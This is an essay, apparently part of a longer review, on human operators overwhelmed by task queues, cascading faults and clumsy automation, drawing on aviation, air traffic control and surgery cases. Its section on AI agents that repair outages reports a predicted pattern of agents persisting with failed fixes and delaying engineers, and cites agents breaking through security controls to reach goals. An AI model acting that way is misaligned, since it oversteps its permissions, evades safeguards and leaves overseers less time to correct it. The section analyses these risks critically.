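They argue that a tipping point requires only that unresolved interruptions accumulate and that the accumulation eventually reduces performance. But the operator's work rate must also fall below the rate at which interruptions arrive. In the burst example, an operator who slows from two tasks a minute to 1.5 still clears the backlog of 20 tasks, though it takes 40 minutes instead of 20. The backlog keeps growing only if the operator slows to less than one task a minute, the rate at which new tasks arrive. Spare capacity therefore moves the tipping point further away, and may remove it if even a badly stressed operator can work faster than tasks normally arrive.

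People close to the tipping point may have little warning. Until they reach it, working harder succeeds, which teaches them that they can cope with a little more. The backlog also grows while they step back to rethink, so Rudolph and Repenning recommend firm rules set in advance, such as the hour at which Everest climbers must turn back even if they have not reached the summit. This advice suits a surge of familiar tasks better than a new kind of emergency.

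### Does performance decline above 70%?

Designers often use a simpler rule based on utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell write that operators perform significantly worse when utilisation is above 70%. The user guidance in SHADO, a program for planning how many operators a fleet needs, is that people begin to underperform when they spend too much of a shift below 30% or above 70%.

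*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, traces the upper figure to two sources. In 1978 David Schmidt modelled an air traffic controller as the server in a queue and found that delays climbed rapidly as the controller's utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported that participants redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and colleagues found a similar effect in 2010 with operators who used planning software to control several drones.

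Schmidt's result concerns delay, which a queue produces even if the controller works just as well when busy. The formula above gives a mean wait of 56 seconds at 65% utilisation and 90 seconds at 75%, with no sudden change at 70% and a much steeper rise at higher utilisation. The experiments, by contrast, suggest that people perform worse when busy. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) supports this with a simulation involving 74 participants. Busier operators left vehicles waiting longer because they directed their attention less efficiently, and a computer model reproduced the results more accurately when it included this effect.

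In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, the chance of an error rose gradually with utilisation rather than jumping at a threshold. They had 28 participants with no air traffic control experience set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. Work periods of different lengths alternated with short breaks, so that utilisation since the start of the last break ranged from 33% to 90%. On the fitted line, the chance of an error is about 28% at 33% utilisation, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The increase is modest but statistically clear.

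This experiment is not a decisive test of the 70% rule. Each new aircraft that needed a decision appeared only after the participant had dealt with the last one, so the queue of decisions that makes high utilisation dangerous could not form. Utilisation also rose with the time since the last break, which might explain some of the extra errors. A straight line fitted to scattered data could also hide a bend. Still, if performance dropped sharply at 70% in every kind of task, the experiment should have shown some sign of it.

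Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking*, is more flexible. In her simulations of an operator who interprets reports from unmanned vehicles, the right range of workload depends on the performance goals and on how performance changes with workload in the particular task. The queueing formula gives another reason to doubt a universal limit. If tasks take five seconds each, a new one waits an average of 45 seconds when the operator is busy 90% of the time. If they take five minutes each, the average wait is five minutes even when the operator is busy only 50% of the time. Whether either wait is acceptable depends on the time available, so 70% is better as a first guess in planning than as a limit on what people can do.

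### How people cope

Saturated operators usually drop tasks, do them less thoroughly, reschedule them or get help instead of working through the queue in order. Each response reduces the load but has a drawback.

Dropping tasks works quickly if people drop the right ones. The crew who flew into the ground near Miami while dealing with a landing-gear light had in effect stopped watching their altitude. Deliberately dropping a task can also lead to losses. Rudolph and Repenning describe a night when five aircraft were on final approach to an aircraft carrier and three of them had mechanical trouble. The ship sent the aircraft in the worst condition to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way. Both pilots ejected unhurt, and the lost aircraft cost at least $38 million. The others landed safely, and Rudolph and Repenning think that giving up one task may have prevented a worse disaster.

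Postponing a task helps if a quieter period is coming, and works best when people decide to do it early. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, participants could ask to delay a drone's arrival at a target to spread out their work. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made just before the deadline always failed. Each request took five seconds to get an answer, and a delay at one target usually shifted the drone's arrival at all the later ones. Experienced people often bring work forward instead, as when pilots prepare for the landing during the cruise. To do this they need to foresee the busy period, and they may have to redo the early work if the runway changes.

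A second person adds capacity but does not usually double it, because the two have to coordinate. The helper also has to find out what is going on, often from the person who has the least time to explain. Suppose that in the burst example an equally fast colleague arrives after five minutes, and the operator stops work for three minutes to brief them. The backlog rises from 10 to 22 during the briefing, which is higher than its peak without help. Once both are working, though, they clear it about seven minutes after the burst ends instead of 20. Calling for help is therefore worthwhile even during a burst, if the operator can let the queue grow for a few minutes. Where the process does not allow that much time, the colleague would need to be there from the start.

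When tasks arrive too fast, doing them less thoroughly can be the most skilful response. In the 1970s the psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio studied air traffic controllers who guided aircraft towards an airport. When traffic was light, they considered many details of each flight and worked out an individual path for it, often a direct one. As traffic grew, they considered fewer details and put aircraft on standard routes at similar speeds. In the heaviest traffic they had aircraft circle in a holding stack, which turned a complicated spacing problem into a simple sequence.

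The controllers' workload grew more slowly than the number of aircraft because each aircraft took less thought. They gave up short routes and low fuel consumption but kept the aircraft apart. Sperandio saw this as a feedback loop in which workload affects the choice of method and the method affects workload. This adaptation has a limit. Once controllers are using the simplest method they know, any further traffic adds its full share of work. From outside, a controller near that limit may look as calm as one who can still simplify.

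### People are not fixed-rate servers

Sperandio's findings also cast doubt on the calculations above, which all assume that the operator works at a fixed speed. *Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on how workload affects service times and found no general pattern. Toll collection got faster in heavy traffic, because drivers who had waited in line were more likely to have their change ready. Other studies found that workers sped up as load increased but slowed down after long periods of overwork. Another pattern was that hospital stays lengthened, then shortened, then lengthened again as the wards filled. Delasay and colleagues conclude that load affects service times through many separate mechanisms, including fatigue, pressure from peers and delays elsewhere in the organisation.

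People also respond to how an organisation divides the work. Knowledge at Wharton describes a California emergency department where patients had shorter waits and stays after it replaced its shared queue with a separate queue for each doctor. In theory, the shared queue should have been more efficient, because no doctor is idle while patients wait for another.

Small changes in an operator's speed greatly affect waiting times near saturation. An operator who receives 1.8 tasks a minute and spends 30 seconds on each has a utilisation of 90% and a mean wait of 270 seconds. If pressure cuts the time per task by 20%, to 24 seconds, utilisation falls to 72% and the mean wait to about 62 seconds. If fatigue instead adds 10% to the time per task, utilisation rises to 99% and the mean wait, by the same formula, eventually reaches 54 minutes. A forecast that assumes a fixed working speed can therefore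 badly overestimate or underestimate waits, and the error is largest when the operator is busiest.

The objection doesn't show that people can escape saturation by working faster. In the ten-minute burst, the operator would have had to work twice as fast to prevent a backlog, and most speed-ups in this research are much smaller. Working faster can also lead to mistakes. If the quicker operator gets one task in five wrong and has to redo it, each successfully completed task takes an average of 30 seconds, as before. A log that counted every attempt would still show a 25% rise in output.

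## Escalation: how one fault produces many tasks at once

After a fault, most of the tasks have the same origin, whereas the burst examples treated tasks as external and unrelated. The fault disturbs other parts of the process, and each disturbance gives the operator something to check, explain or report. In *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, Woods and Patterson (2000) call this growth in work "escalation" and distinguish it from the "cascade", the series of further disturbances in the process itself.

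### From cascade to escalation

The parts of a process are connected by pipes, wiring and shared supplies, so a fault in one part disturbs others. In the Iberian blackout, each power plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest. These disturbances change the readings and often set off a burst of alarms. An operator who had one unexplained reading now has several, and they keep changing.

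As a result, the operator has more to monitor and more possible explanations to test, and an explanation that fitted two minutes ago may not fit the latest reading. Meanwhile, someone has to protect the equipment, check that the protective action worked, and revise any plan that relied on the faulty part.

More people also become involved. Some have knowledge the operator lacks, some can help, and others need a warning because the fault will affect their work. Much of this contact, like much of the diagnosis, goes through computers. In normal running, an operator has attention to spare for finding the right screen or entering a setting, but during a cascade those steps compete with the operator's other tasks. Woods and Patterson argue that a badly designed tool therefore causes trouble mainly when a situation escalates, and they use this to explain clumsy automation.

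They give no figures, but a calculation shows how fast the work could grow. Suppose each disturbance causes m others on average. The total number of disturbances, counting the original fault, is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below one. Suppose also that each disturbance brings three 30-second tasks, and that the operator spends five seconds on each pair of disturbances, considering whether one explains the other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n disturbances.

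| Further disturbances caused by each one (m) | Total disturbances | Tasks | Pairs | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 min |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 8 min |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 19 min |

Between the last two rows, the number of disturbances doubles but the work grows by a factor of 2.25, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of disturbances. However, an operator who recognises all ten disturbances as symptoms of one leak does not need to compare them in pairs, so the amount of work depends on how familiar the pattern is as well as how far the fault has spread.

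### A hydraulic leak during a shuttle launch

Woods and Patterson illustrate the principle with a space shuttle flight. Several minutes into the ascent, a controller on the ground noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit, one of the machines that power the shuttle's hydraulics. The mechanical systems controllers immediately recognised a leak. Their tasks then fell into three overlapping groups:

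| Stage | Tasks | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| On finding the leak | Find the criteria for aborting the launch; calculate the leak rate; decide whether to continue | Mechanical systems controllers |
| Before the shuttle moved from ascent to orbit | Report the leak and its severity; plan how to learn more while protecting the equipment; change the order of shutting down the power units; tell the astronauts | Also the flight director, the rest of the control team and the astronauts |
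| After the first response | Answer questions; reopen issues that had seemed settled; assess contingencies; reconsider the docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth | Also controllers of other affected systems, the engineers who designed the power units, and extra staff |

The team made the most urgent decision quickly because the symptoms were clear and mission control had set an abort limit in advance. A short calculation showed that the leak was slow enough for the mission to continue. The next decision was harder because the team wanted to protect the power units and also learn more about the leak. They changed the shutdown order to get more diagnostic information.

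A fault too small to stop the launch thus made work for a growing number of people. Some of that work took little effort, since colleagues could overhear the news on the controllers' shared voice channels and didn't need a separate briefing. The later meetings took time but also let the teams check one another's assessments for errors.

The case is an example of growing work, but not of saturation. Mission control could call in specialists as questions arose, and nothing in Woods and Patterson's account suggests that the controllers fell behind. A single operator with the same tasks would have had to leave some undone.

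### Responses that cause further events

People's responses to a disturbance also change the process. Woods and Patterson note that acting late, or sometimes too quickly, can make the difficulties worse and raise the tempo later. The Spanish grid operators' measures against the oscillations damped the swings but had the side effect of raising the voltage.

Two flight simulator scenarios in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) show how late and hasty responses could each do this. In one, an engine's oil temperature started to rise about nine minutes after take-off, and a crew that did nothing for two minutes got a warning that required them to shut the engine down. In the other, a bird strike stopped one of four engines and damaged two more, which kept surging until the crew reduced thrust. A pilot who has just lost an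 engine in a climb may well want more thrust, which here would have prolonged the surging.

In the calculation above, suppose the operator takes one action for each disturbance, and one action in ten goes wrong and causes another disturbance. That raises m from 0.8 to 0.9 and the work from 8 minutes to 19. If one action in five goes wrong, m reaches one and the average total has no limit. Hurried people tend to make more mistakes, so the error rate may rise with the backlog, much as in Rudolph and Repenning's model.

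### Late handover

Automation can delay when people learn of a cascade. A controller that keeps correcting a disturbance also keeps the main reading normal, so the operator may see nothing wrong until the controller reaches its limit. If the controller then disengages, the result is a late handover, in which the operator gets control with most of the available time already gone.

Suppose a tank can lose 50 litres before a pump runs dry, and it develops a leak whose rate rises from zero by one litre per minute each minute. Without automation, the level starts to fall at once and the operator has 10 minutes. A controller that can refill the tank at up to 30 litres a minute keeps the level constant for half an hour, until the leak reaches that rate. If the controller then keeps refilling at its maximum rate, the operator again has 10 minutes from the first visible fall. If it switches off and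 the refill valve closes, the operator has 97 seconds.

(The figures are invented.) The controller provides an extra half hour in either case, but the operator can use it only if something other than the level, such as the position of the refill valve, reveals the leak. In the last case, the leak has also grown much larger by the time the operator takes over.

Something similar happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in February 1985. An outer engine lost power at 41,000 feet, which pulled the aircraft to one side. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it kept the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel steadily further the other way. Meanwhile, the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. The crew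 could have seen the angle of the wheel, but it was easy to miss while they were dealing with a failing engine.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of fewer than twenty laboratory experiments that compared different degrees of automation, from systems that help people interpret information to systems that select and carry out actions. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less work to do, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

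This finding concerns how well people respond to a failure, not how many tasks it creates. It suggests that an operator of a highly automated system needs longer to diagnose a fault, which makes a late handover more dangerous. The routine benefit of automation remains, so a designer who removes automation to improve performance in rare failures loses that benefit during normal operation.

### Air France 447

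In the last minutes of Air France flight 447, the pilots faced a sudden handover and rapidly changing information. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed those minutes from the flight recorders. Two co-pilots were in the cockpit, and the captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The automatic thrust also disconnects and one co-pilot takes the controls. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60. A stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
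| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. He then reads out system messages in a disorganised way. |
| 31 s | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 feet to about 37,000. |
| 45 s | The second co-pilot starts calling the captain. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The first co-pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. |
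| about 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| about 2 min 12 s | The first co-pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning sounds again. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends. |

By the definition above, this was not a late handover. The aircraft was in level flight at a normal speed when the autopilot disconnected, so the automation had used little of the margin. The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, but they had to work out what had failed while flying by hand at high altitude.

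The timeline also shows how a response can cause a further event. Ice crystals had blocked the speed sensors, and the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. During that time the aircraft climbed and lost about 50 knots of real speed, which brought it closer to a stall. The crew also needed more help, but the captain came back more than a minute and a half into the event, not knowing what had led up to it.

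The recorders did not capture everything that matters for judging the crew. They stored the speeds on the left and standby displays but not on the right one, in front of the co-pilot who was flying. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never referred to the stall warning, though it sounded for 54 seconds. It is unclear from the recordings whether they failed to notice it, disbelieved it or were too busy to discuss it. It is also unclear how the first co-pilot interpreted the warning when it returned as he lowered the nose. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a stall, but he may have thought the alarm meant he was doing the wrong thing.

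Much of the order in accounts of the accident comes from hindsight. The causal sequence in BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012) starts with a temporary inconsistency between the measured speeds, followed by control inputs that destabilised the flight, and then the crew's failure to connect the missing speeds with the right procedure. This is a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, but the crew did not know that the inconsistency was temporary or which indications would later prove important. The table above has the same hindsight bias, since it leaves out most of what changed in the cockpit.

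### Signals that come and go

Clewley and Nixon (2021), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, count about thirty changes in the state of the aircraft's systems during the first 99 seconds, or one every 3.3 seconds. Some indications switched between believable and unbelievable values. Clewley and Nixon suspect that pilots find such changes especially hard to handle when the event is also unfamiliar.

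To test this, they showed short animations of two cockpit messages to 65 pilots who all flew the same type of aircraft for one European airline. One message, about low pressure in the de-icing system, is common in service, while the other, about the system that measures the aircraft's attitude, is rare. Each message appeared either once for two seconds or twice for one second. The pilots then had up to 15 seconds to choose what they had seen from six options.

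| Message | Display | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Continuous | 64 of 65 | 7.0 s |
| Common | Intermittent | 64 of 65 | 7.3 s |
| Rare | Continuous | 42 of 65 | 8.9 s |
| Rare | Intermittent | 27 of 65 | 11.3 s |

Intermittence hardly affected identification of the common message but made the rare one much harder to identify. An operator who needed 11.3 seconds for each change on flight 447 would have met three more before finishing the first, although this comparison is too harsh because pilots don't treat every change as a separate problem, and the response time included reading the options and moving an answer on a screen. Clewley and Nixon tested two messages online, with nothing else for the pilots to do. Their result is good evidence that familiarity helps pilots recognize intermittent messages, but little evidence of how long a crew would take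 in flight.

Familiarity gained in training may not carry over easily to other situations. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) cites a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues in which pilots quickly recognised abnormal events presented as they had practised them, but had trouble when similar events came up in a different context.

### Staying with the first failure

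An operator who recognises the first problem may still be slow to notice the next one. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures*, studied this effect, which psychologists call cognitive lock-up. Her 85 participants monitored automated aircraft functions and faced either one failure or two in a row. As she expected, people reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster, especially to the second failure.

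The participants were students aged 18 to 39, who watched displays similar to those of an Airbus A320. According to the press release *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), the autopilot failed first and an engine second. If the order was always the same, part of the delay in reacting to the engine failure might come from differences between the two failures, since an engine warning may be harder to spot. A delay can also be sensible. Someone who finishes with the autopilot first reacts late to the engine without having lost track of it. The delay matters most when the second failure is the more urgent one.

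Besides staying with one task for too long, people can stick to one explanation. Rankin and colleagues describe a tendency to explain away readings that do not fit the first interpretation. The two habits can reinforce each other. An operator who believes the autopilot caused all the trouble has little reason to look at the engines, and without looking won't find evidence there against that belief.

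### Several hazards at once

A cascade can also present an operator with several hazards almost at once. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, simulated this with an autonomous car and an autonomous drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the car, or up to three other drones on the drone, starting fractions of a second apart. The 18 participants then reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order.

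Hazards could come from eight positions around the car, all on one level, and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated in the direction of the hazard, or both. They rated workload about 15% to 20% higher for the drone, depending on the display. With screens alone, they rated the demands of the situation at 3.9 on a ten-point scale for the car and 5.8 for the drone, and their own understanding at 5.0 for the car and 4.3 for the drone. The vest improved self-rated awareness of the situation without detectably increasing workload.

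The added demand is plausible evidence that spatial complexity makes simultaneous hazards harder to follow. But participants had unlimited time to answer, so the experiment did not test saturation. The drone scenario also differed from the car scenario in several ways, including a more complicated vibration code. Participants' ratings of their own awareness may not match what they noticed.

In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked well for a single hazard but confused people when there were several, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with simple pulses. If they had tested only single hazards, they would probably have kept the worse design. Woods and Patterson expect this kind of mistake from designers who concentrate on textbook cases.

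### AI agents that repair outages

Software companies traditionally keep an engineer on call to deal with outages. The software developer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first, gather the evidence, and call a person only if the problem is really new. He has founded a company on this idea. If it worked as intended, people would handle fewer incidents and start each one with part of the diagnosis done.

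In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will repair many outages successfully but will eventually make a complex one worse. To be useful, agents need permission to change the system without asking. Hochstein worries that they will keep trying to repair a fault they cannot handle, and that engineers will join in only after several attempts have failed. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

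This would combine a late handover with the feedback described earlier. Suppose an outage becomes irreversible after 30 minutes and an engineer needs 20 minutes to diagnose and repair it. If an agent first makes three failed attempts of four minutes each, 18 minutes remain, two fewer than the engineer needs. If undoing or ruling out each attempt takes another three minutes, the engineer needs 29. If the agent had stopped after one failed attempt, the engineer could still have finished in time, 27 minutes into the outage. But the engineer alone would have finished in 20, so the agent would have shortened the outage only if its notes had saved more than seven minutes.

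Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, and he cites no outage that happened this way. He bases it partly on a talk by OpenAI about security incidents in which its agents pursued their goals by breaking through security controls. Those incidents show that agents can act in unexpected ways, but not how often an agent would worsen an outage or whether it would do so more often than a tired engineer at night. Investigators could learn this by comparing outages that agents handled first with similar ones that people handled first, provided they also counted the outages that agents fixed before anyone noticed.

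### Are the incidents selected?

Much of the evidence for escalation comes from incidents that someone thought worth studying. A fault that an operator fixes in a minute rarely becomes a case study, so case collections overrepresent faults that spread. Woods and Patterson say they saw the pattern in many fields, in both simulated and real incidents, but they do not report how many faults failed to escalate. Rankin and colleagues' evidence is similarly limited because it consists of 48 surprises that 20 pilots remembered. The researchers treat these accounts as approximate and draw no statistics from them.

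Woods and Patterson also argue that skilled operators hide poor design by ignoring or working around awkward tools when they are busy. This is quite possible, but it makes their claim about escalation harder to refute. Without a separate measure of the work, the claim would fit whether operators struggle or cope, because those who cope may have adapted to the escalation.

Clewley and Nixon report that at least thirteen other crews, from five airlines, had trouble with their speed readings similar to Flight 447's. None of those flights crashed, but Clewley and Nixon say that each crew appeared to have mismanaged the event, without adequately diagnosing or responding to it. The cases suggest that this fault often overtaxed crews but seldom killed anyone. However, investigators looked for these cases because of the Flight 447 accident, and they may have missed crews who coped so well that they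 reported nothing.

Simulator studies avoid part of the selection problem because every crew gets the same events. Woltjer and colleagues gave one scenario to 12 airline crews and another to 10. The crews differed widely in how they coped. Those who did well switched often between immediate control of the aircraft and longer-term planning, and worked in what Hollnagel called the tactical or strategic mode. The study suggests that some crews can manage escalating events. It cannot show how often faults escalate, because the designers scripted the failures. In the second scenario, for example, the automatic thrust was disabled by a lightning strike unrelated to the overheating oil.

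A better test would start with faults instead of accidents. Researchers could take every fault of a certain kind in a plant over a year and count the disturbances that followed each one. Before learning how each event ended, they would separately count the operators' tasks, calls and interactions with the computer in each minute. The escalation principle predicts that operators' work increases as disturbances multiply. It would count against the principle if their work usually stayed level while a fault spread, and they weren't dropping tasks or falling behind. The clumsy automation explanation would fail if operators dealt with the computer mostly in quiet minutes, or if doing so was no more harmful in busy minutes than in quiet ones.

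## Why information from a machine is also work

Designers usually add information to a control room to help the operator, and often it does. But an operator who has fallen behind is short of time, and every message takes some. The argument that extra information can worsen saturation runs as follows:

1. An operator has to notice a message, read it and fit it to what they already know.
2. The time for this comes out of other tasks.
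3. Machines produce more messages when the process is in trouble.
4. Operators then have the least time to spare.
5. A message can therefore cost more time than it saves, especially during trouble.

### How far the premises hold

The time a message takes varies widely. Clewley and Nixon's pilots needed about seven seconds for a common cockpit message and more than eleven for a rare, intermittent one. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, cite measurements showing that the eyes rest on one spot for an average of about 225 milliseconds in reading, but 500 to 600 milliseconds in air traffic control. Four seconds on a message is therefore as long as about seven looks at the traffic. Some signals, such as the pulses from Wang and colleagues' vibrating vest, seem to take much less time.

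Reading information from a machine may help keep an operator engaged in a quiet hour, but in a busy one it takes time from other tasks. When Willems and Heiney gave air traffic controllers a new planning tool, those in the assisting position looked less at the radar display and more at the tool.

Machines produce more messages when something goes wrong. This is clearest with alarms, since one fault can set off many. Diagnostic systems can do the same. Woods and Patterson recount that the nuclear industry tried to automate fault diagnosis in the early 1980s. The systems could not work on their own, and they added to the flood of data that operators faced whenever a fault spread, so the industry abandoned them. But some machines go silent when something goes wrong, like the controller that hid a leak by refilling the tank, or the stall warning on Air France 447. The operators in those cases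 needed more information, or needed it sooner.

Operators generally have the least time during a fast cascade of failures, but a slow cascade may leave them hours in which an extra page of data does no harm.

### Four seconds of reading

Suppose 30-second tasks arrive every 37.5 seconds on average. The operator is busy 80% of the time and, by the queueing formula given earlier, a new task waits 120 seconds on average. A designer then adds a line of text to each task that takes four seconds to read and doesn't change the rest of the work. Each task now takes 34 seconds, utilisation rises to 91%, and the mean wait rises to about 330 seconds. With 7.5 seconds of useless reading per task, the operator would have no spare time and the queue would grow without limit. If the text instead shortened each task overall, from 30 seconds to 26, utilisation would fall to 69% and the mean wait to about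 59 seconds.

Most messages help with some tasks and not with others. Suppose that each one takes four seconds to read and saves 20 seconds when it is useful:

| Share of messages that help | Average time per task | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 s | 91% | 330 s |
| 10% | 32 s | 85% | 186 s |
| 20% | 30 s | 80% | 120 s |
| 30% | 28 s | 75% | 83 s |
| 40% | 26 s | 69% | 59 s |

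An aid breaks even when one in five of its messages helps the operator. Below that it makes the operator slower, though the operator may find this hard to notice. With an aid that helps one time in ten, an operator could truthfully describe several occasions when it saved 20 seconds, even though the average wait had gone up by more than half. By this argument, some aids are worth using and others are not, and quite a small difference in usefulness can separate them.

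The delay a message causes also depends on how busy the operator is when it arrives. If the same 30-second tasks came only every two minutes, four seconds of useless reading would raise the mean wait from 10 seconds to 13. A designer who tested the aid under those conditions would reasonably conclude that it was harmless.

These are long-run averages, so the ten-minute burst described earlier gives a more realistic comparison for a short incident. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each task needs 20 minutes to catch up after the burst. Four more seconds of reading per task raises this to 29 minutes, and four fewer lowers it to 13, so the effect is still large.

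Errors matter as well as waiting time. If an operator gets one task in ten wrong and has to repeat it, each successful completion takes 33.3 seconds on average instead of 30. A three-second message that prevented all these errors would save slightly more time than it took. If one of the errors could destroy the plant, the message would be worth having even if it made the queue considerably longer.

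### Wiener's airline crews

Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for aids that add work at the wrong time. For Woods and Patterson, the wrong time includes periods when workload, tempo or stakes are high. They think designers should focus on how the tasks an aid adds are spread across quiet and busy periods, and on whether people can still manage their own workload as a situation escalates, rather than on total or average workload.

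A late change of runway is a common example. The crew of an older aircraft turn a few knobs and fly the new approach, while the crew of an automated one may start typing it into a computer, heads down, as they descend towards an airport in heavy traffic.

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. The 757 was an early airliner with a "glass cockpit", in which screens replace many of the dials and a computer can fly most of the route. Pilots rated their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. Roscoe (1992), in *Workload in the Glass Cockpit*, reported that more than 90% considered the new displays a big step forward, but about half said automation did not reduce their workload. Wiener concluded in his own summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, that such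 cockpits require less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing and monitoring. He wrote that workload "may be increased or decreased", and noted that crews spent less time looking outside near airports.

Both halves of his sample could have been right. Suppose automation removes 20 minutes of work from the cruise on a two-hour flight but adds three minutes of programming to the last ten minutes, which already contained eight minutes of work. Total workload falls by 17 minutes, but the pilot now has 11 minutes of work to do in the last ten. Pilots will report less work if they think of the whole flight and more if they remember the approach.

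The survey cannot show that this is what happened, since it recorded pilots' opinions, not how they spent their time. Roscoe, a medical consultant to Britannia Airways, also objects to the wording of the key statement, "Automation does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now." It includes a reason to agree, which may have influenced pilots' answers. The statement is also a poor test of clumsy automation because it is about total workload, and a pilot could disagree with it and still find the approach harder than before.

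Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large US airline in 1998. They received 562 usable replies to 2,909 questionnaires, so the sample may overrepresent pilots with strong views. One statement was that automation did not reduce pilots' workload. Wiener's pilots had split almost evenly on it. These pilots were also divided but leaned towards disagreement, with an average of 2.69 on a scale where 3 is neutral. Those with more hours in automated aircraft were more likely to disagree with the statement, while those with more total flying hours were more likely to agree.

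Responses to a related statement changed in the opposite direction. More pilots than in Wiener's study agreed that they sometimes spent more time setting up and managing the automation than they would have spent flying by hand. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that the two airlines may have had different policies, or that denser traffic now required more reprogramming in flight. If traffic was the reason, practice had made the computer easier to use, but pilots had to use it more often.

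### A new monitor in heart surgery

An anaesthetist in heart surgery watches the patient's blood pressure, heart rhythm and other measurements, gives drugs, and must sometimes do several things within a few minutes. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed what happened when a hospital introduced a new computer system for monitoring these patients. The system combined functions that earlier equipment had kept more separate, and automated some of them.

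Cook and Woods followed 22 procedures, most of which used a heart-lung machine. They used process tracing, reconstructing step by step what people saw, what they were trying to do and how they used the computer. The physicians ran into a series of problems. Measurements were behind windows and menus, so an anaesthetist had to manage the screen as well as the patient. The new mental and physical burdens tended to come at times of high demand.

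The physicians adapted both the set-up of the system and the way they worked with it. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, which also describes new computer technology in operating rooms for heart surgery, calls this tailoring and suggests that designers could learn from it. For example, if physicians take trouble to keep one measurement permanently on the screen, they probably need it at moments when they have no time to look for it.

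These observations are good evidence of when the burdens arose, which is hard to establish with surveys. They are weaker evidence of how much the burdens mattered, because the physicians were still learning the system and the observations cannot show how much work the old equipment would have caused over the same period.

### Flight management computers

The computer that Wiener's pilots programmed is the flight management system. Pilots type in a route, altitudes and speeds, and the system can then guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until landing. It has many modes, or ways of controlling the aircraft, and can switch between them without a new command.

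*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined studies of pilots' experiences with this system in service and an experiment on how well they understood it. In the experiment, 20 airline pilots performed simulator tasks designed to reveal gaps in their knowledge. The pilots generally managed routine tasks well, and the gaps appeared mainly in unusual situations where time was short.

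*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) paraphrases pilots as saying that they wanted to know what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next, but didn't want it to interrupt them when they were busy. Crews who misunderstood what they had set the system up to do seldom noticed from the displays. They usually found out when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where they thought it would level off, which left them less time to correct it.

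Woods and Sarter found such surprises most likely when the system acted without having just been instructed to, the pilot did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing. The same cockpit could give pilots too little feedback and also interrupt them too often, so removing messages would not fix the weak feedback. A display that made the next mode change obvious would give pilots one more thing to look at, but it might save them a minute of working out what the aircraft was doing during a descent.

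Most of the misunderstandings had no serious consequences. Woods and Sarter attribute this largely to skilled pilots and airlines, who developed routines for avoiding the awkward features. Some training managers thought the most important lesson was when to switch the automation off.

### Experiments on the amount of information

In the field, a new system changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell whether people struggle with the amount of information or with bad menus. Laboratory experiments can change the amount of information and nothing else, or let people choose how much they want.

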